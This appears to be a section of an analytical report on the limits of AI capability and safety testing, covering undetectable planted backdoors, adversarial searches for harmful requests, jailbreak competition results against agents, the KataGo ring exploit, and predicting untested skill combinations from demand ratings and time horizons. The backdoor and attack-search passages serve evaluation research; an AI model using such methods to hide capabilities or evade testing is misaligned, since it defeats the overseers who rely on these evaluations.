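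Deliberate tampering could also put exceptions into an otherwise regular model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for any class of model, someone can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient tester limited to queries can detect. This is mainly a reason to control who has access to the training process. It is not evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers.

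### When a user searches for the exception

How much an exception matters depends on who will encounter it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. A customer in a snowy region would face this rarely tested condition on almost every trip.

Srivastava's paper is an unreviewed preprint, but the proof of its simplest result is easy to follow and resembles the hidden-block argument. Suppose one car always fails in snow and another never fails. If there is at most a one-in-six chance that the tests include any snow, the two cars will usually produce identical results. Any estimate of the failure rate for a driver who meets snow on every trip must then be off by at least 21 percentage points on average for one of the cars. More tests in the same dry conditions would hardly reduce this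 error.

When malicious users deliberately search for harmful capabilities, the worst case matters more than the average. Suppose that one ordinary request in a billion brings out a harmful capability. Someone who discovers a request that works can repeat it, vary it and share it, and for everyone who receives it the rate is no longer one in a billion. The average over ordinary users is then a poor measure of the danger, which depends on whether any such request exists and how hard it is to find.

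The hidden-block theorem limits anyone who can only submit queries, so it does not by itself give attackers an advantage over testers. An attacker with a million queries is as likely to miss a randomly placed block as a tester with the same number. But users together submit far more queries than testers do, and attackers can keep searching after release.

In practice, attackers do much better than random guessing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks from a public competition got AI agents to show 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours after a single attempt, and got most agents to show nearly all of them within ten attempts. These were mostly failures of safeguards, so they show how well people search, not how many hazardous capabilities the models had.

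A search of this kind works because successes follow a pattern, so an attacker can use one partial success to decide where to look for the next. Testers can use the same pattern if they have comparable expertise, access and time.

### When testers search first

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) uses the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases to explain the value of a deliberate search. A million random tests would almost certainly find no failures, but someone trying to cause one may succeed quickly. The paper argues that if a capable and determined attacker cannot cause a failure, that is strong evidence that one won't happen by chance.

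This approach succeeded in the board game Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to let a large ring of its own stones be captured, a trick that human experts could learn and use against several superhuman programs.

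KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents had been a poor guide to its worst-case performance. To find the weakness, the attackers needed to be able to run KataGo's network on any position they liked, though they could not read its internal numbers. They began with early, weaker versions of KataGo because a beginner would have lost almost every game to the finished program. A search for a hazardous combination of skills may have no similar easier starting point if the model fails every attempt until all the skills are in place.

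Wang and colleagues found the ring trick after fixing an earlier weakness, so finding and fixing the first had not shown that there were no others. The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while it was behind. Finding it took only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. They added a rule that prevented the mistake and repeated the search. The new attacker, which used the ring trick, won all 1,048 of its games against the repaired program when KataGo did not look ahead.

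Models can now do some of the searching for capabilities. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses one model to invent tasks for another and assess the results. This method revealed surprising abilities and failures. It makes a wider search practical, but the searching model may miss a hazard that a specialist would think of.

How much we learn from a search that finds nothing depends on how capable the searcher is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a test with a fixed attacker is relevant only to the extent that the attacker would have found a failure if there was one. Its authors suspected that several defences had only made failures harder to find, and stronger attacks sharply reduced the measured accuracy of the defended systems.

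Testers can check whether a search method works by planting something for them to find with it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a version of the system with a known weakness and running the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure to find one in the original system is little evidence that none exists. Capability testers could similarly train a copy of a model to have a harmless ability that appears only when a task combines certain skills, without telling the searchers which skills.

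Suppose a developer thinks, before the search, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a hazardous combination. If the search would find 90% of such hazards and finds none, the probability falls to about 2.4%. If it would find only half, the probability falls to about 11%. The planted abilities can help the developer estimate the detection rate, but real hazards may be harder to find than anything the testers thought to plant.

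A successful search does not measure how common hazards are, and Eshra and colleagues distinguish attacks that elicit a behaviour from methods that estimate its probability. But the developer can then guard against each dangerous combination that the search finds.

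## Predicting untested combinations from general competence

Such searches find dangerous combinations one at a time. A developer who could predict which untested combinations work would need to test far fewer of them. Prediction is possible only if the combinatorial argument's fourth premise, that one result is no evidence about any other, is false.

### Why one result is evidence about another

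A model that can read a map, compare prices, convert currencies, plan a schedule and write an email in French, all in one task, will probably still succeed if the email has to be in Spanish. On a list of 1,000 skills, every set of five differs by one skill from 4,975 other sets, because each of the five skills can be replaced with any of the remaining 995. Even if a successful test were evidence only about these sets, it would be evidence about nearly 5,000 other combinations.

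More distant combinations are related too, because the same network performs them all. When Zhao, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned small models on combinations of literary and rhetorical skills, the models also got better at combining other types of skills, such as logic and common sense.

The most direct evidence comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, in which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They trained a predictor on a model's results for some benchmarks and used it to forecast the results for others. Given one question the model had answered correctly and one it had got wrong, the predictor identified which was which about 75% of the time. If results on different benchmarks were unrelated, no predictor could do better than 50%.

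So the fourth premise is false as stated. The weaker version, that one result does not determine another, still holds, because the predictor was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### One number for many tests

Psychologists have long used factor analysis to study why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the pattern. Suppose four models take three tests:

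| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 70 |

The scores mostly rise together. The correlation is 0.98 between maths and coding, 0.95 between maths and law, and 0.86 between coding and law, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly in step and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, finds the weighted total of the three scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. Once the tests are on equal scales, this total captures 95% of the variation in the table.

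A tester who skipped the law test and predicted its result from the maths score would overestimate model C. The straight line that best fits the table gives a law score of 56 for a model that scores 60 in maths, but model C scored 60 in maths and only 50 in law. Model B also scored 50 in law, though its maths score was 20 points lower.

The share of variation that one factor explains also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general competence and an unrelated part specific to the test, and the specific parts have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. If the sample includes everything from tiny models to the best available, general competence might have a standard deviation of 20 points. It would then explain

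20² / (20² + 10²) = 80%

of the variance. Among the leading models alone, general competence might vary by only 5 points, and the share would fall to 20%. A tester who knew a model's general competence exactly would typically be off by 10 points in either sample. A large share of explained variance is therefore compatible with a poor prediction for any one model.

Studies of language models have run into this dependence on the sample. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes early work that found a single dominant factor, strongly correlated with model size. Zhou and colleagues point out that the factors changed between a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues and a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac. Human populations are stable enough for this kind of analysis, but each new generation of AI models can change the factors.

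Item response theory, which exam designers use, also assigns one number to each test-taker, but it gives every question a difficulty as well. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply success falls off as questions get harder. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is 2, it has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 4. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a similar method to place models on a single scale, based on their results across many benchmarks.

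The formula is less useful for an untested combination because nobody knows how difficult that combination is. Testers normally estimate a task's difficulty from the results of models that have already tried it. To predict a result for a task that no model has tried, they need to judge its difficulty from the task itself.

### Rating a task by what it demands

Zhou and colleagues do this with 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are for knowledge of different fields. The last two are for how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+" (level 5 and above). The researchers separately rate how hard the answer is to guess.

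In a well-known puzzle about false beliefs, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and then Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look for it, a model has to track what Sally believes. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding minds.

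Rating 16,108 questions on every scale by hand would take too long, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate them using a written guide to each level, with three examples. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. Agreement between GPT-4o and this consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

Next, the researchers estimated each model's abilities. For each scale, they selected the questions that had no higher demand on any other scale, then plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which a curve fitted to these points crosses 50%. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, based on 3,785 questions. It can still fail questions at level 3, but less often than questions at level 4.3.

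The result is an ability profile, which a tester can compare with the demands of a new task. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it reaches only 2 on the second scale, where the task demands 4. Its surplus on the third scale does not help. An inability argument uses the same reasoning when it rules out a route to harm because the model lacks one necessary skill, but here ability is a matter of degree.

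Predicting from these ratings might also reduce the combinatorial problem. With six levels on each of 18 scales, there are about 102 trillion possible demand profiles (6¹⁸), more than 12 times the number of five-skill sets from a list of 1,000. The researchers had questions for at most 16,108 of these profiles. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that the six most informative scales, which have only 46,656 possible profiles, gave predictions nearly as good as all 18.

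This method also merges skills into groups, and it carries the same risk that two tasks with identical ratings can require different abilities. Finding a flaw in a web browser and speeding up a database might both rate 4 for logic and 4 for knowledge of the formal sciences. A model that can do one may still fail at the other because of something the ratings leave out, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its predictions are.

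### How accurate the predictions are

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple checks, such as whether a question's demand for logic is rated above 3. The forest uses a question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly.

The researchers evaluated the predictor with two measures. The AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. If the predictor gives each of 100 questions a 70% chance of success and the model answers 66 correctly, the error for that group is four percentage points.

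They compared the random forest with two other predictors that work from the text of the question. One uses the average of the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture how words are used. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to predict success. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Calibration errors are in brackets, in percentage points.

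| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

The simplest baseline, a model's average accuracy, gives every question the same probability and therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separated successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training the predictor that uses demand ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip. The demand ratings helped most on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing.

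The models differ in a way that matters for safety testing but isn't visible in the averages. The next table shows the AUROC for the four most accurate models from OpenAI and Meta.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks | New benchmarks, fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
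| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest accuracy of the 15 models. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings separated its successes from its failures barely better than the fine-tuned Llama did, although the probabilities based on the ratings were much better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline in prediction quality on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their collection, which has few very hard questions and lacks many combinations of demands. They expect better coverage to make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but have not shown this.

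These models are now old, but the study appeared in *Nature* only on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure may come from the preprint, which gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models on familiar tasks. If so, it is neither a share of correct predictions nor a result for new tasks.

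Predicting a model's average score on a whole benchmark is easier than predicting its answers to single questions, because many of the errors cancel out. Bean and colleagues use 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions that represents a benchmark. They sort the questions into clusters with similar demands, test the model on one question from each cluster, and weight each result by the size of its cluster. They combine this with a second estimate from curves of success against demand. Their average error was 3.2 percentage points using 0.25% of the questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, and 2.9 points using 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

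Other methods choose the questions based on which ones earlier models got wrong. One of them needs the results of 319 models on the full benchmark. Bean and colleagues object that these methods assume future models will fail on the same questions as their predecessors. The assumption is especially doubtful for a safety tester, who wants to know what a new model can do that the old ones could not.

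### Multiplying success rates

A tester who has measured each skill separately can make a rough prediction for any combination of them. Suppose a task needs five skills, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and the failures are independent. The model will complete the task with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Failures may not be independent, but this can't lower the predicted success rate much. Each of the five skills fails in 5% of attempts. In the worst case, no two skills fail in the same attempt, so 25% of attempts fail and the model succeeds 75% of the time. If all five always fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time.

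| Success rate of each skill | Five skills, independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 95% | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 80% |

The guarantee is strong only when the skills are reliable and few. With 20 skills at 95% each, the chance that all of them succeed is 36% if they are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not.

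All these figures hold only if the model performs each skill as well in combination as it does alone. The leading models came close to this on Skill²-Bench, but small losses accumulate over several steps. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 72.8% on single-skill tasks and 68.2% on mixed tasks. Over five independent steps, those accuracies would give success rates of 20% and 15%, so a tester who used the single-skill figure would overestimate the model's success by more than a third.

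The condition can also fail completely. If two operations each succeed 95% of the time and the condition holds, the pair must succeed at least 90% of the time. In the experiments with strings of digits, models that did well on each operation alone averaged at most 7.6% when one prompt required both.

A model can also succeed at a combination more often than estimated. For example, a model that can run code may use it to check its own arithmetic. If checking lets the model correct four out of every five failures, a skill that succeeds 95% of the time rises to 99%, and the estimate for five such skills rises from 77% to 95%. A tester who measured each skill without tools would miss this improvement. For a leading model with ordinary skills, multiplication gives a reasonable first guess, but the model's actual success rate could fall outside the table's "lowest" and "highest" values.

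### Task length as a predictor

METR uses one number, the 50% time horizon, to summarise how demanding a task a model can handle. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This measure is attractive for untested combinations because an expert can often estimate how long a task would take a person before any model has tried it.

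A simple model shows how to get from the horizon to a prediction. Suppose each additional hour of human work brings the same risk of failure, as if the task were a long chain of small steps. If the horizon is *h*, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

With a horizon of 16 hours, the model would complete a five-hour task about 80% of the time, a 32-hour task 25% of the time and a 106-hour task about 1% of the time. METR fits its own curves differently, and real tasks need not follow this one. But the example shows that a model can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at the 106-hour task would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

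METR cautioned in May 2026 that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, a length Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. The predictor is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, where it is most needed.

Length also doesn't reflect the kind of work involved. Zhou and colleagues include length as only one of their 18 demands, and give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. The exercise is harder than a single addition but needs no more ability in arithmetic. If a model gets each addition right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 82% of the time. One difficult proof might take a person just as long and be entirely beyond the same model.

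### Uneven ability

If general competence alone determined models' scores, and more competence always meant a higher score, every test would rank models in the same order. The rankings of leading models do not always agree. In a table OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, although it leads on other tests. A small reversal can come from chance or from differences in the software around the model, but general competence alone cannot explain a real one.

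The ability profiles suggest where such differences come from. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic, quantitative problems and picking out relevant information. They also seemed better at understanding people's minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. Some of these gains appeared even in a model with seven billion parameters.

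A small model can therefore have a modest average score and still be strong at the skills needed for a particular harmful task, especially if the attacker can look up the missing facts. How hard a task is for people also doesn't reliably predict whether a model can do it. The researchers note that current models may solve very hard university mathematics problems but struggle with some basic arithmetic.

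A score on a "reasoning" benchmark is little help in predicting a model's performance on an untested combination unless the tester knows how much reasoning the benchmark and the combination each require. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

### When competence does not carry over to harm

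Predictions from competence can also be too high, particularly when a person has to carry out part of the task. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of whether mid-2025 AI models helped novices with biology laboratory work and found no significant benefit on their main measure.

The composition model suggests one way good advice could make little visible difference. Suppose a laboratory procedure has five steps. A novice gets correct instructions for each step 80% of the time from ordinary sources and 95% of the time from an AI model, and carries out correct instructions successfully 60% of the time. If all these outcomes are independent, the novice completes the whole procedure 2.5% of the time with ordinary sources and 6.0% with the AI model. In a trial with 100 people in each group, about three would succeed with ordinary sources and six with the AI model, a difference that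 could easily arise by chance.

These numbers are invented, and the true benefit in the trial may have been zero. But they show why a result without a significant benefit does not rule out an effect that would matter if thousands of people tried. The example also assumes that novices in both groups do the hands-on work equally reliably, but a model that could watch the work and correct mistakes might raise the 60% as well. The trial's result applies only to novices using the models it tested, so it does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models or what a novice could do with a newer one.

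### Presuming ability and ruling it out

If a model is good at every skill in a combination, a developer has reason to presume that the combination works until a test suggests otherwise. This presumption will sometimes be wrong, as it may have been for novices in the laboratory, and the developer will then have restricted something harmless. Competence gives no similar reason to presume that a model is safe, because a high score is evidence of what the model can do, and that may include something hazardous.

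General competence also makes a model's failure on a test less reassuring. Suppose a model with a harmful capability would show it in 30% of attempts, and the model being tested fails ten times in a row. If the tester had estimated a 20% chance that it had the capability, based on its other results, that chance falls to 0.7%. If the estimate had been 80%, it falls only to 10%. After the same ten failures, the more competent model is still about 14 times as likely to have the capability, so the tester would need to run more attempts or find out why it failed.

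Low competence is better evidence that a capability is absent, but only when it is in a skill that the harm requires. A poor average is not enough, because the model may be weak in areas that don't matter. Weak elicitation is also a problem, because a predictor trained on results from a poor harness will forecast only what the model can do with that harness. The two harnesses that ARC Prize used with GPT-6 Astra would give very different ability profiles.

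### Rare and extreme cases

The predictors above are good at averages and ordinary questions. Hazardous capabilities are more likely to involve tasks near the limit of what a model can do, where there is the least data. Zhou and colleagues report that the best models' success rates were still well above 0% at level 5. The scale groups all harder tasks into "5+", so a predictor that uses these ratings cannot distinguish a task just beyond a doctoral student from one that no human has ever done.

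The ability curves extend past level 5, but partly by assumption. To fit each curve, the researchers added a point at level 20 where success is zero and gave it half of the total weight. Bean and colleagues do something similar. This is a sensible way to keep a curve from taking an absurd shape, but it means that a forecast for level 7 or 8 comes from the fitted curve rather than from tests at that level. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales from 5 to 10+ for the hardest questions.

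Good calibration on average is also too coarse for rare events. An average calibration error of one percentage point is excellent for deciding whether to trust a model with low-stakes tasks such as homework. But if the true chance of success at a harmful task is one in 10,000, forecasts of zero and 1% are both within one point of it, even though 1% is a hundred times too high. The average error on a whole benchmark is larger, at about three points, while one unexpected success among 10,000 questions changes the score by only 0.01 points.

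Prediction can still reduce the cost of a search. Suppose a developer lists 10 million very difficult harmful combinations, and the model can complete 100 of them. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.88, as good as the best result for GPT-4o, might flag 80 of the 100, along with a fifth of the rest. Testing the roughly 2 million flagged combinations at $300 each would cost about $600 million instead of $3 billion, but would miss 20 hazards. Only about one flagged combination in 25,000 would be a real hazard.

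The developer also cannot safely ignore combinations with a low predicted chance of success. Suppose 1,000 untested harmful combinations each have a 1% chance of being within the model's ability. On average, ten of them will be. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 99.996%. If all 1,000 depend on the same missing skill, and so work or fail together, the probability is only 1%. The developer cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth without knowing why the combinations would fail.
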